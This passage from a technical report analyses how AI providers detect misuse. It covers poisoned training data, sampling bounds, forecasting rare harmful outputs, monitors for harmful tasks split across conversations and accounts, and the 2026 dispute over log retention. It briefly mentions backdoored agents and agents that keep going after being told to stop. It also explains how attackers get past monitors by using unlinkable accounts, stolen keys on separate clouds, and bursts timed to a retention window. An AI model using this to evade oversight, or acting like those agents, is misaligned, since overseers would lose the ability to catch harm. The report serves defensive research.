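(1 − e^−0.7)⁷ ≈ 0.8%.

The false-match rate is lower while the filter is still filling up, so if every document were different, a single pass would produce about 350,000 false matches. A second pass can check the flagged documents exactly, because the program needs to store full fingerprints only for them.

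An auditor with a little more memory could store a 64-bit hash of every document instead of using a Bloom filter. The hashes would take about 2.1 gigabytes, and the chance that at least one pair of different documents shares a hash is about 0.2%. At this scale, the lower bound is no practical obstacle. It matters more for live traffic, where the number of records keeps growing. If a service handled a billion requests a day (an invented figure), the Bloom filter would need 1.25 gigabytes for each day, or about 456 gigabytes for a year. That is still far less than the text would take, but the filter would eventually outgrow any fixed amount of memory.

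Exact matching finds only attackers who reuse text without changing it, but the same structure can hold MinHash bands, which also match near-duplicates. With FineWeb's 14 bands per document, the example has 3.64 billion entries. At 20 bits each, they take up 9.1 gigabytes and produce false matches for about 0.1% of documents.

The calculations so far can also show how many of the 260 million documents must be poisoned for each method to detect the poisoning. The table assumes that readers and filters recognise every poisoned document they examine.

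| Method | Poisoned documents needed |
|---|---|
| Read 10,000 random documents | 78,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one |
| Read a million random documents | 780 for a 95% chance of seeing one |
| Scan everything at a 0.1% false positive rate and review the flags | 29,000 if one flag in ten is to be real |
| Look for exact copies, then confirm the matches | 2 |

### What a clean sample of live traffic proves

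Sampling is also the simplest way to check a deployed model. If an auditor reads *n* random conversations and finds nothing harmful, the harmful share is probably small but need not be zero. If the true share is *q*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* conversations is (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

*q* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

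If an auditor reads a random sample of *n* conversations and finds no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a clean sample of 10,000 conversations, the limit is 0.03%, which would allow 300,000 harmful conversations a day in a system that handles a billion. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor has to read three million conversations without finding any harm. If the auditor recognises only half of the harmful conversations, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

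Some real incidents are much rarer than that. Anthropic's search of roughly 481 million transcripts found four incidents in seven runs. A random sample would have needed about 35% of the transcripts, or nearly 170 million, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those runs.

The rule also assumes that the sample is representative of the traffic. If auditors find no harm in a sample from March, that gives them little evidence about attackers who first appear in April.

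Detectors on live traffic face the base-rate problem too, and a provider can't discard flagged actions as freely as it can discard training documents. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that inspects each action an agent wants to take. It caught every harmful action at a false positive rate of 1.73%. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day would cause about 17 false alarms a day, each of which interrupts legitimate work or needs review. Every harmful action in the test was the same command in a different conversation, so the perfect recall is limited evidence that the monitor would catch other harmful actions.

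### Forecasting behaviours too rare to appear in a test

The rule of three uses only whether each answer was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by measuring the probability of a harmful answer. A model may refuse a query a hundred times in a row and still have a one in a thousand chance of answering it.

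The researchers call the probability that a query produces a harmful response its elicitation probability. In a large deployment, most of the risk often comes from the few queries where this probability is highest. The researchers found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way with the number of queries. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, then −log *Q*(*n*) falls by roughly the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

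Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log *Q* has fallen from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. If the pattern continues, the next values are:

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ *Q* | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
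| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

The first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts. The forecasting method converts each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plots it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to the size of the deployment. Extreme value theory predicts such a line for many kinds of data.

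Many small probabilities can also add up to a large risk. If a model receives 100,000 queries and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer to each query. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, this fell to 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of the extremes, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

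Forecasts that are too low are a safety concern because they give false reassurance. The extreme-value method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

The researchers also ran a smaller test that counted any answer with useful instructions. They sampled each query at least 100 times, which takes much more computing than reading off the probability of a fixed answer. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In another experiment, they forecast how likely a model was to choose multiple-choice options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, and were off by about 5 percentage points on average.

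Before releasing a model, a developer could use such forecasts to decide how sensitive its live checks must be. The researchers also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, as a warning that a model is getting close to harmful behaviour. But their tests extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, and a commercial service may have to forecast much further from a test of ordinary size.

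The method also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, but real attackers change their requests when old ones fail. Backdoors are an even harder case, because ordinary test queries don't contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' fully trained poisoned agents never produced the harmful command on a standard set of 300 ordinary requests, so a forecast based on those requests would have put the risk near zero.

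## Whether related requests can be linked: detecting coordinated misuse

To catch a harmful task that someone has split into harmless-looking parts, a monitor has to connect the parts. Within one conversation this is fairly easy, because the model needs the earlier messages anyway. Across several conversations, the provider has to know that the conversations belong to the same account. If the parts come from different accounts, the only link may be the similarity of the requests.

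### Parts within one conversation

Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) built an early monitor for split tasks. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a lightweight program that tracks a user's requests through a session and evaluates them together. Other researchers have since used its test data, DecomposedHarm.

Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful tasks from this dataset, each split into three to thirteen requests, and had a language model play the agent that carries them out. They let each monitor flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. The last column shows how often the first flag came at a useful time, during the harmful part of the conversation.

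| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Harmful conversations caught | First flag at a useful time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The conversation so far | The purpose of all requests together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The conversation so far | The agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another model picked from the conversation | The agent's current action | 93.2% | 49.5% |

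Reading the whole conversation helped the monitors find harmful tasks, but it also made the monitor that judged purpose flag tasks too early, often just before the agent's first harmful step. Some early flags are useful warnings, but many fell on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. The monitors that judged actions had a related weakness, and most of them flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the task turned harmful.

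Giving a monitor a longer history is not always enough. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed the task, while one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses the timing problem with a monitor that checks each response before the user receives it. The monitor looks for the earliest response that, combined with the previous answers, would give the user enough to cause harm. This allows harmless preparation but blocks the response that would supply the last missing part.

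### Parts spread over one account's conversations

A user can split a harmful task across several conversations, so that a monitor that checks one conversation at a time gets only fragments. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for monitors that keep information from a user's earlier conversations.

The researchers needed questions that would give an attacker a reason to split a task. An attacker has no such reason if a freely available model can answer the question or if the protected model answers it directly. The researchers therefore kept only questions that weak models got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and strong models without safety training could answer. Of 4,800 candidate biology questions, 50 met these criteria, and they added some questions on cybersecurity.

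GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a weaker model split the questions and combined the answers, the figure rose to 50.6%.

The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a monitor rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Llama Guard, reading one request at a time, scored 0.71 on ordinary attempts to trick a model but only 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. After training on examples of the same attacks, those scores rose to 0.89 and 0.76. The harmless requests in this test were also parts of biology questions, so the test was harder than one with everyday traffic.

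A simple way to add memory is a sliding window over the user's latest requests. It worked when about half of a user's requests were harmful and failed when harmless requests greatly outnumbered harmful ones. If 10 of a user's 400 requests belong to a harmful task and are evenly spread, a window of 100 requests contains only two or three of them.

The researchers' own monitor instead keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old they are. A language model reads them together and decides whether to block the user. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With Llama Guard, a smaller, specially trained model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

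This list can also fill up with harmless requests. If the first scoring step rates just 10% of the user's 390 harmless requests above the harmful ones, those 39 requests fill all 30 places and the harmful ones are left out. In the benchmark, a large share of harmless requests raised the false positive rate considerably for every monitor.

The design assumes that the provider can link a user's conversations through a stable account, so it would miss the Dunmore break-in, which came from two accounts.

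### Grouping requests from many accounts as they arrive

The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues drops this assumption and compares requests from all accounts. Parts of the same attack tend to share traces of their common goal, and the monitor tries to find these by grouping similar requests as they arrive, a technique called stream clustering. It handles each request in five steps:

1. A standard stateless monitor reads the request with its conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
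2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, as in Clio.
3. The program compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster. If the nearest centre is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and the program updates the centre. If not, the request starts a new cluster.
4. The program stores the request in the cluster's list of suspicious examples, which it sorts by score and clears of duplicates.
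5. If the request has a high score, or if its cluster has collected enough suspicious requests from different sessions, a second language model reads it together with the most suspicious earlier ones. This model decides whether to refuse the request. All other requests go through.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and there are two clusters, network administration with its centre at (1, 0) and restaurant work with its centre at (0, 1). A request to check some passwords has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). To measure similarity, the program multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 0.8 for the first cluster and 0.6 for the second. If the minimum similarity is 0.7, the request joins network administration. A request for a poem has the embedding (−0.8, 0.6) and scores −0.8 and 0.6, both below the minimum, so it starts a third cluster.

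Several weak signs of misuse can together trigger a check by the second model. Suppose a score of 0.9 is high enough to refuse a request outright, and the program calls the second model when a cluster's three highest scores are each at least 0.4 and total at least 1.5. If three accounts have sent requests in the same cluster that scored 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6, the total is 1.55, so the next request to join the cluster goes to the second model even though none of the three came close to 0.9. The second model is instructed to treat a harmful pattern across several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one.

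These invented settings would miss the Dunmore break-in because it consists of only two requests. A lower threshold would catch it but would also send many pairs of ordinary requests from network administrators to the second model.

### Why the monitor does not regroup everything

Regrouping all stored conversations, as Clio does, should produce better clusters, but a live monitor would have to do it for every request. With 100,000 stored transcripts, each regrouping would take about ten billion comparisons, whereas comparing the new request only with the centres of 1,000 clusters would take 1,000.

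Each comparison takes one multiplication for every number in the embedding. With 1,000 numbers per embedding and 100 requests a second, regrouping would take 10¹⁵ multiplications a second. Comparing requests with the centres would take 100 million, which one ordinary processor can perform.

The faster method sometimes puts a request in the wrong cluster or splits one campaign between two clusters. The program corrects some of these mistakes by merging clusters that repeatedly match the same conversations. Its memory use grows in proportion to the number of clusters.

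### What the monitor caught

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic. The attacks were exercises from cybersecurity competitions, which the researchers told the monitors to treat as forbidden. One model split each exercise and gave the parts to agents without revealing the overall goal. The researchers mixed these conversations at random with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones, mostly records of coding agents and web chats. The stateless and stateful monitors used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini.

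| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateless | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Stateless | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateless | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The ranges cover several settings of the stateful monitor. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the stateful monitor, which tracks activity across accounts, either caught about 11 more campaigns in every hundred or halved the number of false alarms. It also detected attackers sooner, after 25.4 harmful steps at the 99th percentile, compared with 37.2 for the stateless monitor. Missed campaigns count at their full length, so this difference partly reflects the stateful monitor's higher recall.

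For about 99% of requests, users waited hardly any longer than with the stateless monitor. The rest went to the second model and took noticeably longer.

These are improvements, but the false positive rates are too high for a large service. With 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a rate of 1.47% means wrongly refusing about 400 conversations, more than the total number of harmful ones. Anthropic's latest classifier for weapons questions refused only one query in 2,000. A provider could send flagged conversations to human reviewers instead of refusing them, but it would lose some of the speed the design was meant to provide.

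The recall figures are also generous, because a campaign counts as caught if even one of its requests is refused. An attacker who is refused help with one part may still finish the task another way.

Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then spent two months trying to defeat it, using 1,159 user identities. They found that it sometimes placed related requests in neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long, which caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to consider several nearby clusters at once and remove duplicates from the stored evidence.

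The testers also found that the monitor unexpectedly caught many ordinary attempts to trick the model, because people who make them try variants of the same text in different sessions. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material accumulated in other sessions, but within a single conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens.

Brown and colleagues say that the monitor does not solve the problem. It works only when the parts of an attack leave enough similar evidence, and its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. Real campaigns are probably far rarer than one conversation in a hundred, so a provider would first have to filter out most of the harmless traffic.

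### Grouping requests by purpose

Similarity of meaning is a poor way to link requests when the parts of a task have little in common, such as listing machines and checking passwords for the same break-in. TwinGate, the system by Sun and colleagues, is designed to learn which requests serve the same harmful purpose. It does not use account names, network addresses or any other sign of identity.

The researchers collected 8,681 harmful goals, had several language models split each one into parts, and trained a small model to give all parts of the same goal similar embeddings. The training also pushed these harmful groups away from harmless requests, but it did not pull related harmless requests together. When the researchers grouped related harmless requests as well, the system performed much worse.

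TwinGate first checks whether a new request means almost the same as an earlier one. If so, it repeats the earlier decision, which protects common harmless questions. Otherwise, it finds the earlier request with the most similar purpose and refuses the new one if the similarity is above a threshold. The first part of any split task gets through because there is no earlier part to compare it with. When TwinGate stopped an attack, it did so at the 2.65th request on average.

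TwinGate stopped at least one part of more than 76% of harmful tasks while refusing fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. The researchers also tested a sliding-window monitor modelled on Yueh-Han and colleagues' work. It wrongly flagged more than 10% of requests, partly because the test mixed all users' traffic and the window could not follow one user.

The system needs a lot of memory. One 40-gigabyte graphics chip held the embeddings of about six million requests, and the system keeps two sets. A hypothetical service with a billion requests a day would need about 170 chips per set to remember a single day. Merging similar embeddings reduced the number stored to a quarter of the number of requests with little loss in performance, but performance fell sharply at a tenth. At a billion requests a day, a false positive rate of 0.2% would also mean two million wrong refusals a day.

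### Two worlds with the same log

Even with better embeddings and more memory, a provider cannot always tell whether related requests come from one attacker or from unrelated people. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful task, and many honest people also ask for such parts. The accounts could belong to a single attacker who combines the answers on a private computer, or to three strangers who never share anything. If the requests, times, accounts and network addresses are the same in both cases, the provider's logs are identical.

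Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that any monitor that works from the log must therefore make the same decisions in both worlds. If it allows all three requests, the attack succeeds in the first world, and if it refuses any of them, it turns away an innocent person in the second. A monitor that makes random choices has the same problem, because it makes each choice with the same probability in both worlds.

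The complete history does not help, because the two histories are also identical. Embeddings, summaries, suspicion scores and the model's internal numbers do not help either, because a program computes them all from the same requests. Khaddaj and colleagues make the same kind of argument about cats in hats, using two identical datasets instead of two identical logs.

The proof applies to accounts that leave no usable trace connecting them. It shows that a provider cannot make up for this missing linkage with more storage or a better model. Real attackers, however, often reuse tools, passwords and phrases, and a monitor can use any such trace to link accounts.

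### The trade-off for a single attempt

A provider that cannot identify the attacker can still stop an attack by refusing everyone who requests a necessary part of it. Sun and colleagues calculated how many honest people the provider must refuse to do this.

Each harmful task needs several parts, and for each part there are some matching harmless requests, in which an honest user asks for the same thing. The provider has to block only one part to stop the task, so it should choose the part with the fewest matching harmless requests. Let *D* be the sum of these smallest numbers over all the tasks. Let *B* be the number of matching harmless requests that the provider is willing to refuse, on average, during one attack campaign. If the attacker tries each part only once, the lowest success rate the provider can guarantee for every task is

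success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

Suppose there are two harmful tasks. The first needs three parts, which have 10, 4 and 7 matching harmless requests. The second needs two parts, which have 6 and 12. The smallest numbers for the two tasks are 4 and 6, so *D* = 4 + 6 = 10. The provider can stop both tasks by refusing every request for those two parts, but this turns away ten honest users. If it is willing to turn away only five on average, it can toss a coin at the start of each campaign and block the two parts only if the coin lands heads. The attacker then succeeds half the time, which matches the formula for *B* = 5.

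No rule can do better under the paper's assumptions. For the part with four matching harmless requests, the provider sees five requests it cannot tell apart, and any of them is equally likely to be the attacker's. A rule that blocks the attacker's request with probability *p* must therefore also block an average of 4*p* harmless requests. The argument also assumes that no two tasks share a part, since blocking a shared part would stop several tasks at once.

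### Ninety-one tasks

To test the theory, Sun and colleagues had a language model write programming tasks with a harmful purpose, which they ran only in an isolated environment. They kept 91 tasks that protected models refused as a whole but answered when split into parts, 365 in total. In the simplest case, each part has one matching harmless request, so *D* is 91. To stop every task, the provider must then refuse 91 of the 365 matching harmless requests, or 24.9%.

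The researchers also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts by rewriting the originals for innocent settings. Some parts had fewer harmless requests than others, so the provider could choose those parts. *D* was 1,998, and full protection meant refusing 17.5% of the harmless requests. The table applies the formula to both cases.

| Matching harmless requests refused | Attack success, one match per part | Attack success, 11,393 matches |
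|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 71.5% |
| 10% | 59.9% | 43.0% |
| 17.5% | 29.6% | 0% |
| 24.9% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages refer only to harmless requests that match a part of a harmful task. If one request in a thousand is of this kind, refusing a quarter of them would affect 0.025% of all traffic. A provider might accept that, but all the refusals would affect people who do similar work for good reasons, such as programmers and security staff.

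How many honest requests a provider must refuse to prevent a harm also depends on the harm. If honest people almost never request one of the necessary parts, the provider can block that part and refuse almost no honest requests. Some weapons may require such a part, but a break-in that consists entirely of ordinary network administration does not.

Honest users can also make the attacker easier to spot. If the people who regularly ask for a certain part use accounts the provider knows, and the attacker uses a new one, the provider can refuse that part only to newcomers. In the most favourable arrangement, the researchers stopped every attack by refusing about 0.8% of the matching harmless requests. They also tested 800 random assignments of honest requests to accounts. With 1% of matching requests refused, the attacker's median success rate was 80%, and the rate fell between 36% and 91% in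 nine out of ten assignments. These figures assume one attempt per part, and repeated attempts worsen the trade-off.

### What happens when a monitor knows who combines the answers

Sun and colleagues also compared practical monitors with hypothetical ones that had perfect information. A practical monitor could refuse at most 1% of matching harmless requests and 0.5% of other traffic. The table shows results for a single attempt at each part.

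| Monitor | Attack success | Matching harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Best practical monitor within the limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Knows exactly which part each request supplies, and treats all accounts as one | 0% | 22.3% |
| Has the same knowledge, but treats each account separately | 100% | 0% |
| Also knows who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

Even when the monitor interpreted every request perfectly, it was of little use unless it could link related requests. When it treated all accounts as one user, it flagged honest people for each other's requests. When it treated each account as a separate user, it missed every attack from new accounts. It made no mistakes when it was told who had combined the answers.

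The results for the practical monitors are weaker evidence than the proof. Every monitor that used a general language model as a judge used the same small model, with 2 billion parameters. One of them imitated the clustering design by Brown and colleagues and stopped nothing. The original used a stronger model, so this result is little evidence of how well the original would do. TwinGate also stopped nothing at the setting that met both limits. When the researchers applied only the 1% limit on matching requests, its settings blocked between 43% and 63% of ordinary traffic.

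These results seem hard to reconcile with the 65.8% of campaigns that the clustering monitor caught, probably mainly because the harmless traffic differed. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among general coding and web tasks, few of which would have asked for the same things as the attacker. Sun and colleagues surrounded every attack request with honest requests for the same part. Real traffic presumably falls between these two cases, and where it falls will vary by harm. Public data do not settle the question because they don't show which accounts belong together or who shares answers outside the service.

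### Reliable identity

A provider can overcome the limit by obtaining information that the log does not contain, most directly by verifying its customers' identities. Banks in the United States and the European Union already have to do this, and Brown and colleagues suggest in their 2025 benchmark paper that AI providers could build on such checks. If accounts A and B belonged to the same verified person, a monitor could read requests 1 and 7 together and might recognise the break-in.

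Identity checks would reduce privacy because the provider would hold a record connecting a person's legal name with everything they asked, including questions about health, money or politics. Some people would lose access because they have no suitable documents, and others, such as journalists in repressive countries, might stay away. A privacy-preserving credential could reduce the privacy loss by letting people prove that they hold only one account without revealing their names. The provider could still link all of a person's requests to each other.

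Identity checks also cannot show which customers are working together. Two attackers who register under their real names look like two unrelated customers, and a criminal using a stolen account looks like its rightful owner. Verification would therefore work best against a single person with many accounts. It would be of limited use where customers keep their own logs and the provider cannot compare requests across customers.

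### A cost for new accounts

A provider can instead require a deposit, a payment check or a waiting period for each new account. This makes it harder to spread a task over many accounts, even if the provider never learns who owns them. Brown and colleagues add that creating many accounts and switching between them may itself be unusual enough to detect.

How much this helps depends on the attacker's budget. With a deposit of $20 per account, a task that needs ten accounts would tie up $200, which might deter a teenager but not a criminal group. The nearly 5,000 accounts that Anthropic banned during Alibaba's distillation campaign would have tied up nearly $100,000, a small sum for a large company. The same $20 could keep out students and people in poor countries who want only one account.

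Limits on what new accounts may do similarly give attackers a reason to wait and honest newcomers a worse service. The favourable result for known accounts also depends on most honest users having a history with the provider, which may not be true of a fast-growing service.

### Control over how answers are used

The remaining approach limits what an agent can do, so the provider has less need to know who is asking. Sun and colleagues suggest narrower permissions, restricted tools and isolated environments that keep an agent from reaching outside systems. In the Dunmore case, the provider could let its agent test passwords only on networks whose owners had given permission. Request 7 would then fail from either account, even if no one had linked it to request 1.

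This could work well for agents, because they need the provider's tools to act. Security testers would have to prove they had permission for each job, and small firms or volunteers who look for flaws might find this too slow. Someone at the provider would also have to check the proofs. An agent in an isolated environment cannot reach outside systems, so it cannot do much of the work people want from it.

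A provider has much less control when the answer is text or code that works on its own, because the user can copy it and combine it with other answers on a private computer, where the provider's restrictions no longer apply. The provider can withhold such an answer until it has checked the user's purpose, but every honest user who asks for the same thing must also wait.

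## How much history may be kept, and by whom

A monitor can link two requests only if somebody still has a record of the first when the second arrives. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about who should keep that record. Both companies accepted that some misuse can be seen only by looking at several requests together, and both wanted customers such as banks, hospitals and law firms, many of which do not want an AI company to store their data.

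### The dispute from June to November 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and responses from its most capable models for at least 30 days, including those sent through cloud partners such as Amazon. It then deletes them unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep them. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, misuse of these models could do more harm, and some misuse can be detected only across many requests. The rule started with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and now also covers their 5.1 and 5.2 versions. It changed nothing for consumer plans, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

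OpenAI already kept its abuse-monitoring logs for thirty days by default, but eligible customers could opt out. Anthropic removed the opt-out for its best models, though customers could still use older ones with zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it too.

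Regulated companies mostly accepted the security argument but still found the rule hard to accommodate, as Anthropic later acknowledged. A bank that lets a new supplier store its data has to notify customers, change contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Some firms must also restrict who sees certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. They accepted human review of the alerts but wanted their own staff to do it.

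On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions while the customer keeps zero data retention. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the problem, citing examples such as people who coordinate across accounts and agents that continue after being told to stop. But it argued that mandatory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and their promises to the people they serve. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

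Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* presents it as a response to the complaints, and Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers. A public beta opened in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). In the meantime, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic was apparently willing to go without the longer record for these customers for a few months while its real-time classifiers kept running.

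### Where each design puts the data

By November, the two companies' designs for business customers had become similar. The table compares them with Anthropic's standard rule.

| | Anthropic's standard rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | With Anthropic | In the customer's cloud account | On infrastructure the customer controls, or encrypted with OpenAI |
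| Who holds the keys | Presumably Anthropic | The customer | The customer |
| What the automated system reads | Stored prompts and responses | A rolling window of stored prompts and responses | The content of related interactions |
| What signal leaves the system | Flags for Anthropic | A "Safety Case" for the customer, without prompts or responses | A full alert for the customer, and only its category and severity for OpenAI |
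| Who reviews flagged content | Anthropic | The customer | The customer |

The middle column describes a customer who has chosen customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. Anthropic offers these options separately, so a company could choose only one of them.

In all three designs, the provider's software reads the text. Customer-held keys stop the provider's staff from opening stored files, but the monitor has to decrypt the conversations to analyse them. The companies therefore promise that no employee will see the content. This is weaker than promising that the content never leaves the customer.

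The designs differ more in what happens after an alert. OpenAI uses the category and severity to decide whether to act against the customer. It might therefore cut off an honest company without seeing the evidence, and the company would have to share some of its data to appeal. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* pointed out in August that OpenAI had said little about how it would handle false positives.

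Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer, whose security team decides what to do. This makes sense when a criminal has stolen the customer's access key, because the customer wants to stop the theft. It works less well if the customer's own managers are responsible for the misuse, or if nobody reads the alerts. Help Net Security observed that the customer now has to assign staff to review them.

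Customer-held logs also make it harder to improve the monitors. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use the content to train models or classifiers. Anthropic had found mistakes in its classifiers using Clio's clusters of stored conversations, but staff could not examine such mistakes in these customers' logs unless the customers shared the conversations.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) includes interviews with analysts who saw the dispute in similar terms. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. In Gogia's view, zero data retention means that the customer must do the investigating instead of the provider.

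### What Private Inference adds

OpenAI started rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). It had promised a technical white paper for the same month, but journalists who covered OpenAI's privacy products in late November did not mention one, so it may not have appeared. Without it, outsiders cannot check how the system finds patterns or whether staff really have no access.

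On November 25, OpenAI began testing a companion product, Private Inference, with a small group of customers. It uses confidential computing, in which a processor isolates and encrypts the data it is working on so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, adds that others can independently verify the security of this hardware. In this process, called attestation, the processor signs a statement of which software it is running, and a customer can check the statement before sending any data.

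Private Inference protects text while the model is answering, when it would otherwise be readable on OpenAI's machines. A safety check on that text would presumably have to run inside the isolated hardware too. Attestation could then help both customers and OpenAI by showing that the monitor is the program OpenAI promised. If customers or auditors could also inspect that program, they could confirm that it sends out only a category and a severity.

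By late November, OpenAI had not disclosed in detail how Private Inference works, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Updates are difficult because a provider that learns of a new attack wants to change its monitor immediately, while a careful customer wants to inspect each new version first. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that customers must also trust the hardware manufacturer and the abuse monitoring itself.

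### Comparing the logs of different customers

Suppose accounts A and B in the Dunmore break-in belong to two different companies, and the attacker has stolen an access key from each. Each company's log contains only one request about Dunmore. A monitor that reads the two logs separately will find nothing, however long each company keeps its records.

Anthropic says Enterprise Frontier Safeguards allows monitoring across time and accounts, but does not explain in its announcement whether those accounts can belong to different customers. OpenAI also wants to catch people who coordinate across accounts, but does not define which interactions count as related. Both systems could in principle compare customers.

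The published details suggest that such comparisons would be limited at best. According to Pogorelec, when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stay within its environment. An attacker who used one stolen key on each service would then leave two records, and no single monitor could read both.

The alerts contain too little information to fill the gap. If OpenAI learns only that two customers each had a medium-severity cybersecurity alert, it cannot tell whether both alerts involved the same target. This is Alice and Bob's problem of finding a shared record, which no short message can solve in general.

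A monitor could send out more without revealing whole conversations. For example, it could send a fingerprint of each suspicious target's name to a central service, which would look for matches across customers. Simple fingerprints would be easy to reverse, because anyone could compute the fingerprint of every known company's name and check for a match. The service would need cryptography that reveals only the matches. Neither company has described such a system.

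The gap matters mainly when credentials are stolen. Attackers who open ordinary accounts are not allowed to hold their own logs, so the provider can still compare their traffic with everyone else's. But stolen keys are common enough that Anthropic lists them among its reasons for retention. An intruder who controls a company's cloud account might also delete its logs. The provider could detect the deletion by keeping a hash of every record, but it could not recover the deleted contents from the hashes.

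### What a 30-day window misses

A longer record helps only against attackers who work slowly. Suppose a harmful task takes twelve steps spread evenly over 180 days, with one every 15 days. A 30-day window contains about two steps at a time, so a rule that needs four related records never raises an alarm. Four steps span 45 days, so the window must be slightly longer than that to catch them.

An attacker who knows the rule can go faster by sending three requests at once, waiting until they drop out of the window, and sending three more. Twelve steps then take four bursts with three waits between them.

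| Window length | Shortest time for twelve steps without an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 days |
| 7 days | 21 days |
| 30 days | 90 days |
| 90 days | 270 days |

A window therefore slows attackers down. With a 30-day window, an attacker needs three months for a task that might otherwise take an afternoon, and stolen passwords may stop working in the meantime. The delay helps against criminals who want money quickly, but a state-backed group may be willing to wait.

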